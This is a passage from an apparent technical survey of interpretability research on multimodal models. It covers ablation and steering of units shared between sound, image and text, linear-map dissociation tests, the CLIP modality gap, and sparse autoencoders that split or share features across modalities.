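Steering at every token might work by changing how the model handles the question and answer rather than the sound. When Lin and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-Omni only at audio tokens in the emotion task, the shared units still outperformed random units, by 54 to 82 per cent of the margin seen when steering at every token. The shared units also outperformed random units from the same layers, so the effect does not come merely from acting on late layers.

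The random units were probably pushed less, though, because each unit was moved by the difference in its own activity between two kinds of sentence. The shared units were chosen partly for having large differences. A stricter control would use units with equally large differences in text but not in sound. If those units steered audio recognition equally well, the shared units' effectiveness would not come from their match between modalities.

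#### Removing them

For the ablation, Lin and colleagues pooled the shared units for all the labels of a task and set them to zero. They repeated this with longer and longer lists, from two units to about half a million, and noted when accuracy fell by more than 10 per cent of its original value and stayed down. The other three audio tasks served as controls. The results for two of the four tasks were:

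| Task | Model | Units removed when the task declines | Units removed when the other tasks decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Qwen2.5-Omni | 1,618 | 71,812 |
| Emotion | Audio Flamingo 3 | 5,862 | 180,203 |
| Emotion | DeSTA2.5-Audio | 10,336 | 26,763 |
| Animal sounds | Qwen2.5-Omni | 1,745 | 36,014 |
| Animal sounds | Audio Flamingo 3 | 984 | 123,275 |
| Animal sounds | DeSTA2.5-Audio | 5,973 | 5,973 |

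The target task declined first in ten of the twelve combinations of model and task. The exceptions were animal sounds and spoken language in DeSTA2.5-Audio. Among the ten, the result for speaker gender in Audio Flamingo 3 is fragile, because the order held in only 39 per cent of repetitions with resampled test questions.

Unlike the other models, DeSTA2.5-Audio has a frozen backbone, so only an adapter has learned to connect sound to it. It also comes from a different model family and receives a written transcript whenever the system detects speech. For spoken language, at least 83 per cent of the transcripts reveal the answer, so the model can answer correctly without the units that process sound. Transcripts cannot explain the weak result for animals, because 94 per cent of the animal recordings produced none. Perhaps a backbone that was never trained on sound shares fewer units between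 sound and text, but three models are too few to settle that.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the units responded only to the specific word used as a label. They replaced the labels with synonyms, such as "furious" for "angry" and "joyful" for "happy", and selected the units again. At the largest list size they tried, removing the newly selected units lowered emotion accuracy by 16.1 per cent, compared with 18.6 per cent for the original units and no more than 3.9 per cent for random units.

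When the ablation was restricted to audio tokens, emotion recognition in Qwen2.5-Omni declined only after 12,804 units were removed, instead of 1,618, so much of the original damage probably came from ablation at the question and answer tokens. The effect was still selective, since the other tasks did not decline until 189,409 units were removed.

These experiments show that recognising a sound depends on units that also respond to its description. Every task involved audio, so the experiments do not show whether the units are equally necessary for text. Testing this would require removing the units and asking the model about a written story with an angry character.

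### Emotion in voices and faces

Zhao and colleagues did test removal in both directions, in three models that take images, sound and text. They switched off each emotion's units, selected from either voices or faces, while the model judged faces, and again while it judged voices. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the emotion that the units were selected for:

| Task and units removed | Gemma-4-12B | MiniCPM-o-4.5 | Qwen2.5-Omni |
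|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, units selected from faces | −25.8 | −10.3 | −10.4 |
| Faces, units selected from voices | −18.1 | −5.3 | −7.2 |
| Faces, random units | −0.3 | +0.1 | −1.1 |
| Voices, units selected from voices | −14.9 | −5.3 | −11.7 |
| Voices, units selected from faces | −8.5 | −4.1 | −7.3 |
| Voices, random units | −0.4 | −0.5 | +0.1 |

Accuracy on the other four emotions changed by less than three points on average in every case, so the units are fairly specific to an emotion. They are much less specific to a modality. Units from a modality other than the one being tested did 52 to 78 per cent as much damage as units from the tested modality. This figure would be near zero if the modalities used entirely separate sets of units and near 100 if they shared all of them.

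This is surprising given how little the two sets overlapped. Either the few units on both lists account for most of the effect, or many units on only one list also affect the other modality. Switching off the shared units and the rest separately would distinguish these possibilities.

The voice results need some caution because the models were poor at the task. Guessing among the five options would score 20 per cent, and the intact models scored 36 per cent (Gemma), 27 per cent (MiniCPM) and 37 per cent (Qwen). MiniCPM could lose only about 7 points before reaching chance.

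Steering had the opposite effect to ablation. When Zhao and colleagues multiplied the activity of Gemma's face units by 1.5, accuracy on the matching facial emotion rose by 16.5 points and accuracy on the others fell by 4.6. Steering the voice units raised accuracy on the matching emotion by 6.9 points. However, a model that simply answered "anger" more often, for example, would also get more angry faces right and more of the other faces wrong, even if it perceived them no better. The shared units may therefore encode the category that the model is about to report, a possibility that the survey results also left open. Counting how often the model wrongly answers "anger" before and after steering would help to distinguish better perception from a greater tendency to give that answer.

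*From Senses to Decisions* (2026) also intervenes in Qwen2.5-Omni, but it blocks the attention routes that carry information among sound, video and the question, and from them to the last token. This tests how information travels between tokens. Information can take separate routes even when the same units process it.

### Rewriting a fact through one set of units

*Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* comes closest to a double dissociation between image and text units, although it edits units instead of removing them. The units that contributed most on text-only questions and those that contributed most on questions about "the person in the image" had an overlap of only about 0.02 in InstructBLIP and about 0.3 in Qwen-VL.

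The study then taught the models a new fact by adjusting the output weights of one list at a time, using text-only questions for the text units and questions with images for the image units. If the lists worked independently, each edit should change the answer only for its own kind of question. The percentages of questions that received the new answer were:

| Units edited | InstructBLIP, text only | InstructBLIP, image and text | LLaVA 1.5, text only | LLaVA 1.5, image and text |
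|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text units | 88.7 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 25.8 |
| Image units | 86.7 | 84.0 | 63.9 | 88.5 |

Editing the text units worked much better for text-only questions than for questions with images, especially in LLaVA. But editing the image units changed the text-only answers almost as often as editing the text units did, so there is no double dissociation. An adjusted output weight has no effect while its unit is inactive, so at least some of the image units must be active when there is no image. These units were missing from the text list because other units contributed more, and a short list of top units can leave out much of the sharing. The edit may also have given some of these units a new role in text-only answers, since training can amplify even a weakly active unit by enlarging its output weights.

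## Separation that appears only in combinations of units

Editing one list of units at a time showed no double dissociation between image and text questions. There might still be one between directions (combinations of units), as there was between sound and picture in the rotated two-unit code.

### Three tests, from strict to flexible

Saha and colleagues look for such directions with a matrix Q. They compute z = Qh from a layer's activation vector h and divide the entries of z into three blocks: one for function A, one for function B and one for everything else. To ablate a function, they set its block to zero and apply Q⁻¹ to return to the original units. They run three tests, which differ in what Q may do:

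1. Q may only reorder the units, so each function needs units of its own.
2. Q may also rotate the space, so each function needs directions perpendicular to the other's.
3. Q may be any invertible matrix that does not distort the space too much, so the directions need not be perpendicular.

Each test allows everything that the one before it allows. To see what the third adds, suppose a layer stores motion m along (1, 0) and colour c along (0.8, 0.6). No rotation can put these directions on separate axes, because they are 37 degrees apart. But if the units' activations are h₁ and h₂, then c = 1.67h₂ and m = h₁ − 1.33h₂, so an invertible map can separate the two exactly. The condition number measures a map's distortion by dividing the most it stretches any vector by the least. It is 3 for this map and 1 for any rotation.

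In Ostojic and Fusi's terms, only the first test concerns modularity. The second concerns geometry, and the third allows even the geometry to change, because stretching alters angles.

Saha and colleagues train Q in two ways. For networks that perform explicit tasks, they train two linear readouts along with Q, one of which must perform task A from block A alone and the other task B from block B alone. This rewards each block for containing what its task needs but does not forbid it from containing the other task's information, so the evidence for separation has to come from ablation on new trials. The double-dissociation index (DDI) summarises that evidence:

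DDI = max(0, smaller target loss − larger collateral loss).

The target losses are the drops in accuracy on the task whose block is missing, and the collateral losses are the drops on the other task.

### Tasks in recurrent networks

The main experiment used recurrent networks with 256 units, each trained on 11 tasks. In the task called Anti, the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In DM1, it had to report the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU whose output is always positive, and others used tanh, whose output runs from −1 to 1. A second set of tanh networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a context signal determined which of the two they had to report. The index came out as follows:

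| Networks and functions | Units | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, Anti and DM1 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh, Anti and DM1 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tanh, motion and colour | about 0 | about 0 | 0.28 |

For Anti and DM1, the unit scores come from ranking units by how much their activity varied in each task. A learned reordering raised the tanh score only to 0.08. For softplus, the linear map scored slightly lower than the rotation. Every rotation is also a linear map, so the training of Q did not always find the best solution.

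The difference between softplus and tanh fits the energy theory, in which separate units use less energy only if activity cannot be negative. The fit is loose because the training loss that Saha and colleagues describe has no penalty on activity.

An index of 0.28 sounds weak, but it is close to the maximum for the motion and colour task:

| | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 87.2% | 87.2% |
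| Motion block removed | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Color block removed | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remaining block removed | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Subtracting the larger collateral loss (3.6 points) from the smaller target loss (31.4 points) gives 0.278. A perfect dissociation would reach only about 0.37, because guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Removing the third block harmed both decisions about equally, so the two decisions share part of the computation.

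Saha and colleagues also found the single direction that best predicted the motion evidence and the one that best predicted the colour evidence. Each explained over three quarters of the variance, yet removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A network therefore does not necessarily rely on a direction that predicts a variable well.

### Content and style, syntax and meaning

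Pretrained vision and language models have no pair of tasks to ablate, so Saha and colleagues trained Q on matched examples. Each image was matched with one image that had the same content in a different style and another that had the same style but different content. Training pulled each image toward its same-content match in the content block and toward its same-style match in the style block, while pushing other images away.

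The test images were 100 photographs, each rendered in 100 painting styles. For every image, the researchers found its 99 nearest neighbours in each block and counted how many shared its style or its content. The style ratio below is the share of style matches in the style block divided by the share in the content block. The content ratio is the share of content matches in the content block divided by the share in the style block. A ratio of 1 means no separation. The language scores compare how often the ten nearest neighbours in each block include a sentence with the same grammar or the same meaning, and a score of 0 means no separation.

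| Model and score | Reordering | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base, style ratio | 1.1 | 7.2 | 16.1 |
| Swin-Base, content ratio | 1.0 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, syntax score | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| GPT-2 XL, meaning score | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

Most of the other vision models showed the same progression. The exception was the ResNet family, where even the linear map left the style ratio below 1.3. Paraphrases often share words, so some of the success with meaning may come from wording.

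These results are weaker evidence than the ablations. They show that an observer can sort images by style using one block and by content using another, but not that the model would still recognise a cat without the style block. The failure of reordering is also weaker evidence about units than it seems, because Saha and colleagues used the penultimate layer, averaged over positions. In a transformer, that normally means the token vector rather than the feed-forward units, which could be more specialised.

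### Could the map create the separation?

An invertible map can separate any two directions that do not coincide, so a flexible enough map might produce a separation just by fitting the data. The appendix reports several controls for this. In the motion and colour networks, maps trained on the true targets had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled targets and 0.0009 for random maps with the same amounts of stretching. The shuffled targets are the stricter control because those maps were fitted in the same way. Shuffling the content and style labels also removed the separation in Swin-Base.

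As expected, the method also failed to separate things that were closely related. DM1 and a version of it with a delay share most of their computation, and their index never exceeded 0.052. In a set of stylised digits, the method separated content from style but not content from digit category, because an image's exact content determines its category.

These controls make it unlikely that the separation comes purely from fitting, but they do not show that the network uses it. In some of the vision tests, the linear map's condition number reached about 10,000, which means the map can magnify differences that are tiny in the original activations. The retrieval scores use distances measured after this magnification. Saha and colleagues found separation over a wide range of condition numbers, so it does not require extreme stretching, though such stretching may explain some of the linear map's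 advantage over rotation.

Most of these comparisons concern tasks or properties within one modality. The motion and colour task comes closest to testing modality, because the two kinds of evidence enter through separate input channels. In that task, the separation appeared only with the linear map. The networks trained on 11 tasks also had two input channels, and one task, DM2, was the same as DM1 but used the second channel. Comparing DM1 with DM2 would have tested separation by channel directly, but Saha and colleagues did not include this pair among the three they chose.

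### The modality gap

In models such as CLIP, at least one direction separates the modalities. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that all the images lie in one region of the space that CLIP's two encoders share and all the captions in another, even though CLIP's training would lead one to expect a photograph of a dog to end up beside its caption. The paper called this the modality gap and measured it as the distance between the average image vector and the average caption vector. For CLIP, the gap was 0.82 on 5,000 captioned photographs, in a space where every vector has length 1. The paper also found similar gaps in models of video, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

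Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, found that most coordinates of the shared space have similar averages for images and text, but a few differ greatly. Two of those few were enough to separate the modalities perfectly. CLIP's loss depends only on angles, so it favours no axis, and something else, perhaps the encoders or the optimiser, must have aligned the gap between modalities with a few coordinates.

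### Why the gap forms

Liang and colleagues argue that the gap exists before training. A randomly initialised encoder's outputs all point in nearly the same direction. In an untrained ResNet, the average cosine similarity between two outputs was 0.99. Two encoders start with outputs in two different narrow cones, which creates a gap between them. Training preserves this gap, which went from 1.19 to 1.30 in one model. When the researchers rotated the caption outputs onto the image outputs before training, the gap still grew from 0.04 to 0.75, so initialisation cannot be the whole cause.

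A second explanation is the contrastive loss. For image x_i and captions y_j it is

−log [exp(x_i·y_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(x_i·y_j/τ)],

with a matching term for captions. The temperature τ, which CLIP learns, ends at 0.01. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, trained two encoders with identical starting weights on altered copies of the same handwritten digits. There was only one modality and no initial gap. At a temperature of 0.01, a linear classifier could nevertheless tell with 100 per cent accuracy which encoder had produced a vector. Above about 0.09, it could only guess. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) also reports a gap after removing the other proposed causes, and suggests the name "contrastive gap".

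Mager and colleagues trace the effect to pairs that the encoders cannot match correctly. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.35 to a wrong one. At τ = 0.01, the loss with these two captions is 5.0. Halving the difference between the similarities leaves the ranking wrong but cuts the loss to 2.6. At τ = 1, the same change only reduces the loss from 0.72 to 0.71. At a low temperature, the encoders can therefore lower the loss substantially by making an image's similarities to all captions nearly equal, which they can do by packing the captions into a tight cluster some distance from the image.

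Schrodi and colleagues attribute the gap to an imbalance of information, because a caption leaves out most of what a picture contains. They trained models on synthetic digits and varied how many of the digits' properties, up to six, the captions mentioned. The gap shrank as the captions became more complete and closed when they mentioned every property, even when it was large at the start. The gap widened when they removed half or three quarters of each caption in a set of real photographs.

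These accounts overlap. Incomplete captions make pairs hard to match, as did the random crops and noise in Mager and colleagues' digits. In Liang and colleagues' simulation, the force that maintained the gap disappeared when they removed the mismatched pairs. Imperfect matches and a low temperature may together explain much of the gap, with initialisation affecting its size.

### Whether closing it helps

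The simplest way to close the gap is to move the two sets of vectors towards each other. Liang and colleagues found that the best distance depended on the task. Accuracy on satellite images rose from 54.1 to 56.5 per cent with a smaller gap, while accuracy on everyday objects rose from 90.1 to 90.8 per cent with a larger one.

*When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (Sato, Kiyama and colleagues, 2026) explains why moving the vectors too far reduces accuracy. CLIP assigns an image to the class whose name has the most similar vector. If g is the gap and t_c is the vector for class c, moving both sets of vectors by α times g changes the class's score by −α g·t_c, plus terms that are equal for all classes. Classes whose vectors point further against g therefore gain more. Across ten datasets, average accuracy rose at first, then fell as predictions concentrated on a few favoured classes.

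The harm comes from the part of g that overlaps with the differences between classes. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) remove that part from g before moving the text vectors. The move then adds the same amount to an image's squared distance from every text, so the nearest text stays the same. In their experiments, accuracy did not change, but noise in the vectors altered fewer predictions.

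Closing the gap matters more when a task depends on absolute distances. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues, 2026) found that closing it had little effect on retrieval, where the right caption only has to rank first, but clearly improved the grouping of images and captions by meaning. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025) reports that subtracting each modality's average improved searches over collections of both images and text.

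Retraining gives mixed results too. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with the usual loss and with a version in which some of the wrong answers come from the same modality as the query:

| Training | Gap | Modality classifier | Correct caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss, low temperature | 0.88 | 99.98% | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| Usual loss, high temperature | 0.02 | 50.1% | 49.7% | 15.5% |
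| 1% mixing | 0.12 | 74.3% | 75.8% | 54.0% |
| 50% mixing | 0.05 | 54.0% | 75.2% | 46.3% |

The model with the smallest gap was by far the worst at both tasks, so the size of the gap is a poor measure of how well the modalities match. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) also found that the gap did not track accuracy as the encoders grew.

### What the gap leaves open

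Even if one direction separates images from text, the other directions may not. Let c be a concept's strength, and suppose the model stores an image as (1, c) and a caption as (−1, c). The first coordinate identifies the modality perfectly, while the second encodes the concept identically in both. Chowers and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training leads to this arrangement, with a constant gap between images and text in one direction and the two modalities aligned in every other.

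Likewise, the absence of a gap between the image and caption centres does not show that the two modalities share directions. If images are represented as (c, 0) and captions as (0, c), where c is the value of a concept and averages zero, the centres coincide even though the modalities share no direction for that concept.

Real models lie between these cases. Schrodi and colleagues found that the coordinates with the largest gaps vary widely within one modality and hardly at all in the other, so they may also carry content specific to that modality. They also ranked each class's neighbours separately among images and among text. On a set of 100 classes, CLIP's two rankings disagreed on about half of all pairs, which is the rate expected for unrelated rankings, so removing a constant offset cannot make the two spaces match.

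The direction may only mark which encoder a vector came from, rather than represent anything about pictures or language, since Mager and colleagues produced such a direction with two encoders that both received digits. CLIP's encoders meet only at their outputs, so the gap is not evidence about whether units in a fusion layer or a backbone specialise.

To find out what the other directions share across modalities, one could subtract each modality's average, train a classifier to recognise dogs from image vectors alone, and test it on captions. If it works, at least one direction encodes "dog" in both modalities. Other directions might still encode dogs only in pictures, which is one reason to use sparse autoencoders to break the space into many separate features.

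## Sparse autoencoders and the features of joint image–text spaces

A classifier trained to recognise dogs can find directions only for dogs. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for many directions at once, without labels, and leaves the observer to work out what each one responds to. For an activation vector x, it computes

z = Π(Wx + b), then x′ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

where z holds the activations of the latents and d_j is the direction of latent j. The function Π sets most of z to zero. In a TopK SAE, for example, it keeps only the k largest entries for each input. Training makes x′ as close to x as possible. Nothing in this objective rewards the SAE for using the same latent for a photograph and its caption.

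### Modality scores in four models

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on CLIP and three other models that process images and text: SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. They used 600,000 vectors from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and gave each latent a modality score:

modality score = m_image / (m_image + m_text).

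Here m_image is the latent's average activation on images and m_text its average on captions. A latent that fires only for images scores 1, and one that fires only for captions scores 0.

In all four models, the scores clustered at 0 and 1, with some latents near 0.5. When Papadimitriou and colleagues weighted each latent by its average activation, latents that fire for one modality accounted for almost all the weight. Later studies call this pattern a modality split.

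Weighting latents by their activation is more informative than counting them. In SigLIP2, 512 of the 4,096 latents accounted for about 99 per cent of the total activation. Five SAEs trained from different random seeds had an average similarity of 0.16 across all latents, but 0.92 across the 512 most active. The rare latents, such as ones for yaks or Valentine's hearts, often made sense but changed from run to run. The SAE also had more image latents when trained with five images per caption and more text latents when trained with five captions per image, but the most active latents stayed much the same.

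Like most surveys of units, the score cannot distinguish a shared concept from a cross-modal mixture. Also, a latent for a concept that both modalities share need not score 0.5, because captions omit things that photographs show. If chairs appear in 30 per cent of photographs but only 5 per cent of captions, a latent that always fires at strength 1 for a chair scores 0.30/0.35, or 0.86. Such omissions can move scores away from 0.5, but they do not easily explain scores of exactly 0 or 1.

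### How single-modality latents can match a photo to its caption

If photographs and captions use different latents, it is not obvious how CLIP can tell which caption belongs to which photograph. Papadimitriou and colleagues answer with a bridge score for each pair of latents:

B_ij = (average of z_i on the image × z_j on its caption) × (d_i · d_j).

The average is over matching image–caption pairs. A high score means that latent i tends to fire for the image when latent j fires for its caption, and that their directions are similar. Suppose a latent for surfboards in photographs and one for mentions of surfboards in captions fire together in 2 per cent of pairs, each at strength 1. If their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the bridge score is 0.01. The surfboard latent for images was linked to a cluster of latents for related descriptions.

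The bridge scores of all pairs add up to the average dot product between an image's reconstruction and its caption's. A model can therefore match the modalities even if no latent fires for both, because the image contributes a direction d_i that overlaps with the caption's direction d_j. But the score is biased toward latents that fire often. Two latents that fire at strength 1 on every input, with a cosine similarity of only 0.2, would have a bridge score of 0.2, twenty times that of the surfboard pair.

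### A threshold can split a shared direction

Papadimitriou and colleagues also tested how well each latent's direction worked as a classifier separating images from captions. Many of the most active latents separated them very well. Others did little better than chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, even though most latents fired for only one modality.

Π explains this. Suppose the first coordinate of a vector marks its modality and the second records how strongly it represents dogs, so that a dog photo is (1, 0.6) and a caption about a dog is (−1, 0.6). The SAE's dog latent has the direction (−0.1, 0.995), which leans slightly towards captions. The photo's score along it is 0.50 and the caption's is 0.70. If Π keeps only scores above 0.55, the latent fires for the caption but not the photo, so its modality score is 0. However, the lean makes the two scores differ by only 0.2. If scores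 vary much more than that from one input to the next, the direction is a poor guide to modality.

A modality score of 0 or 1 describes the SAE's output after the threshold. The model may still represent the concept along nearly the same direction for images and text.

### Autoencoders that find more bimodal latents

If the threshold causes part of the split, a different encoder should reduce it. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built one from matching pursuit, an older method of signal processing. Instead of scoring all the latents at once, it works in steps:

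1. Find the latent whose direction best matches the vector.
2. Subtract that latent's contribution.
3. Repeat with what remains.

In the dog example, suppose the SAE also has a latent for each modality, with directions (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The photo first activates the image latent, and the caption first activates the text latent. Subtracting that latent's contribution leaves (0, 0.6) in both cases, so the dog latent scores 0.60 and fires for both. Costa and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in real models. On equal numbers of COCO images and captions, their SAE's modality scores were spread much more evenly than those of standard SAEs, with many in the middle of the range. They found similar results in all four models that Papadimitriou and colleagues studied.

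A flatter distribution means more bimodal latents, which fire for both modalities, but it does not show that each one fires for the same concept in both. Costa and colleagues also warn that their method assumes a model's features can be extracted in sequence, which may not suit some representations.

Two other methods reward the SAE for using the same latents in both modalities. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a shared concept has the same average squared activation in images and in text. It trains a matching-pursuit SAE with a small added term that rewards similar latent activations for an image and its caption.

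Dhimoïla and colleagues first tested the extra term on artificial data whose true features they knew. When shared features had identical directions in both modalities, the standard SAE recovered the features' usage patterns with an accuracy of 0.29. The SAE with the extra term reached 0.52, so it still missed nearly half of the pattern. When the directions differed, both SAEs scored about 0.82. The researchers conclude that the extra term does not create bimodal latents where none exist.

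The paper reports that in six real models, including CLIP, bimodal latents carry all of the alignment between images and text, and single-modality latents account for the modality gap. Removing the single-modality latents closed the gap without harming performance. This contradicts the account in which single-modality latents match images with text through bridges. However, the assumption of equal activation is open to doubt, because photographs show chairs more often than captions mention them, so the chair latent would violate it.

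Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, add a penalty on the activations z for an image and w for its caption:

Σ √(z_i² + w_i²).

The penalty is 2 (1 + 1) if the image and the caption each activate a different latent at strength 1, but √2, or about 1.41, if they both activate the same latent at that strength. This penalty and random masking of latents together produced more bimodal latents in CLIP and in CLAP, a similar model for sound and text.

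Kaushik and colleagues prove that whenever a fully split dictionary exists for matching image–text pairs that are similar enough, a dictionary with overlapping codes exists too. The new dictionary allows one more active latent per input and may have as many extra latents as there are pairs. The theorem therefore shows that a split is avoidable for such pairs, but it does not guarantee a compact set of shared concepts.

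Their way of scoring latents is more useful than the modality score for telling shared concepts from mixtures. For each latent, they take the images and texts that activate it, use a separate model to measure the similarity of every image to every text, and average the results, giving more weight to strong activations. A latent that fires for only one modality scores 0. A latent that fires for dog photos and captions about dogs should score higher than one that fires for dog photos and captions about doorbells, whereas the modality score cannot distinguish the two.

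### The same concept in different directions

These remedies all work best if a concept has the same direction in images and in text. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue that the directions often differ, which they call cross-modal feature heterogeneity. They trained one SAE on images and another on captions, then looked for pairs of latents that fired together on matching inputs. In CLIP and three other models, pairs that fired together more reliably had more similar directions, but even pairs with correlations above 0.8 typically still differed in direction.

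One CLIP pair responded to baseball. The image latent and the text latent had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine distance between their directions was 0.42, which means a cosine similarity ρ of 0.58 and an angle of about 54 degrees. Suppose an SAE has to represent both with a single direction of length 1. The best choice lies halfway between them, about 27 degrees from each. It captures (1 + ρ)/2 = 0.79 of each feature's squared length and loses

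(1 − ρ)/2 = (1 − 0.58)/2 = 0.21.

Sharing a latent therefore loses 21 per cent of each feature's squared length, while using two separate latents loses none. For a pair that responded to policemen, at a distance of 0.50, the loss would be 25 per cent. Lee and colleagues prove that when features are very sparse and the SAE has enough latents, giving each direction its own latent minimises the reconstruction error.

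A reward for sharing can outweigh that loss. In their simplified version of Dhimoïla and colleagues' method, with a single concept, the two latents merge when the weight on the reward exceeds 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), which is 0.53 for baseball. With Kaushik and colleagues' penalty and a concept that always has strength 1, the latents merge at a weight of 0.57, and above 1.26 the optimal SAE does not represent the concept at all.

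Lee and colleagues propose keeping the two SAEs separate and pairing up their latents afterwards by correlation. They compared the methods on CLIP, using only the latent activations to match images with captions or class names:

| Method | Reconstruction error on COCO | Correct caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE for both modalities | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| One SAE, reward for similar activations | 0.091 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
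| One SAE, group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Two SAEs, latents paired afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Pairing afterwards gave by far the best retrieval, and the group-sparse penalty's gains came with a larger reconstruction error. The second row is a weaker test of its method because these SAEs used TopK encoders, whereas Dhimoïla and colleagues used matching pursuit. The reconstruction error in that row hardly changed, so the reward may have been too weak to merge many latents.

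The evidence for different directions has limits too. With a correlation of 0.67, the two latents could mean slightly different things, such as a baseball game in photographs and a baseball player in captions. Lee and colleagues also prove that if matching images and captions do not coincide, at least one concept must have different directions in the two modalities. But that concept could be the constant offset between images and text, so the proof does not show that dogs or baseball have different directions. The evidence for those comes from the measured pairs.

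Contrastive training may explain why some concepts match better than others. In the model Lee and colleagues use, each concept contributes to the similarity of matching pairs in proportion to its average squared strength, so training pushes common concepts to align more strongly than rare ones. Rarer concepts should therefore have larger distances.

### Two descriptions of one pair of vectors

The dispute over whether latents are shared is partly about how to describe the same geometry. Let w be the direction halfway between the two baseball directions and u a direction perpendicular to it, in the same plane. Then

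baseball in images = 0.89w + 0.46u,

baseball in text = 0.89w − 0.46u.

An SAE can reconstruct a concept's image and text embeddings exactly with two latents, one for each modality, or with three: w, which fires for both modalities, u, which fires for images, and −u, which fires for text. Each input needs one active latent in the first case and two in the second. Limiting the number of active latents therefore favors splitting the concept by modality. In the theorem of Kaushik and colleagues, overlap likewise requires one extra active latent.

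This also explains the finding that single-modality latents can be removed without harm. The dot product between the two baseball vectors is 0.79 − 0.21 = 0.58. Removing u raises it to 0.79, so the modality-specific parts were weakening the match. They would matter more in a search for similar photographs, because u supplies 21 per cent of the dot product between two baseball images.

Whether baseball has "a shared feature" in CLIP thus depends partly on how many latents the observer allows to be active, but the angle between the two directions does not depend on the SAE, provided the SAEs have estimated them well.

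### The Modality Dominance Score

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, reached a different picture, in which most features are cross-modal. Their Modality Dominance Score takes the image's share of a feature's activation in each matching pair and averages the shares:

R = average of z_image / (z_image + z_text).

The modality score, by contrast, averages the activations first and then computes the image's share of the total. Suppose a latent has activations of 8 for the image and 2 for the caption in one pair, and 0.1 and 0.9 in another. The Modality Dominance Score is (0.8 + 0.1)/2 = 0.45, which looks balanced. The modality score is 8.1/11, or 0.74, because the pair with larger activations counts for more. The dominance score also requires non-negative activations, because values of 0.3 for an image and −0.2 for its caption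 would give a share of 3, and a share cannot exceed 1.

The larger problem is how Yan and colleagues sorted features into classes. They called a feature image-dominant if its score was more than one standard deviation above the mean, text-dominant if it was more than one below, and cross-modal if it was in between. If the scores follow a bell curve, this rule labels about 68 per cent of features cross-modal, whatever the model. If half the scores were 0 and half were 1, the mean and the standard deviation would both be 0.5, the cut-offs would be 0 and 1, and no feature would count as image-dominant or text-dominant. We can therefore learn little about CLIP from the finding that most features are cross-modal.

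Image-dominant features included one for repetitive patterns and one for objects that are partly ocean blue, which captions seldom describe. One text-dominant feature responded to captions about happy couples and another to strong emotion. Features in the middle group responded in both images and text to people exercising and to outdoor scenery.

Yan and colleagues also removed features and measured the probability that a simple classifier gave to a person's original gender label:

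| Features removed | Image inputs | Text inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.834 | 0.709 |
| Image-dominant | 0.785 | 0.709 |
| Text-dominant | 0.828 | 0.639 |
| Random | 0.815 | 0.699 |

This has the form of a small double dissociation, but the way the features were selected nearly guarantees it. Image-dominant features are less active on text, so setting them to zero there changes little. The test also altered the SAE's activations, not CLIP's, so it does not show what CLIP itself would lose.

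### Latents inside language backbones

A backbone processes image and text tokens in the same layers, whereas CLIP uses a separate encoder for each modality. An SAE trained on the backbone's activations can therefore show whether processing images and text together produces features common to both.

Early evidence that a single feature can respond to both text and images came from an SAE trained only on text. According to *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025), Templeton and colleagues found in 2024 that this SAE, applied to Anthropic's model Claude, had latents that also responded to images, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Training the SAE on text alone cannot have created this match, so Claude must already have represented pictures of the bridge and text about it with similar directions. These few latents do not show how common such similarity is.

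Rajaram and colleagues trained SAEs with about 32,000 latents on image and text tokens from five layers of LLaVA-NeXT. For a sample of latents and of the model's own neurons, human raters described what activated each one in images and, separately, in text, then judged whether the two descriptions matched. This procedure excludes units that respond to unrelated things in images and text, which a count of active tokens would include.

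The shares of latents and neurons with matching descriptions both rose in later layers. Latents were only slightly easier to interpret than neurons, but far more neurons than latents responded only to text. One possible reason is that the backbone began as a language model, whereas the SAE was trained on a mixture of image and text tokens. The SAE's dictionary may therefore reflect its training data more than the proportions in the model.

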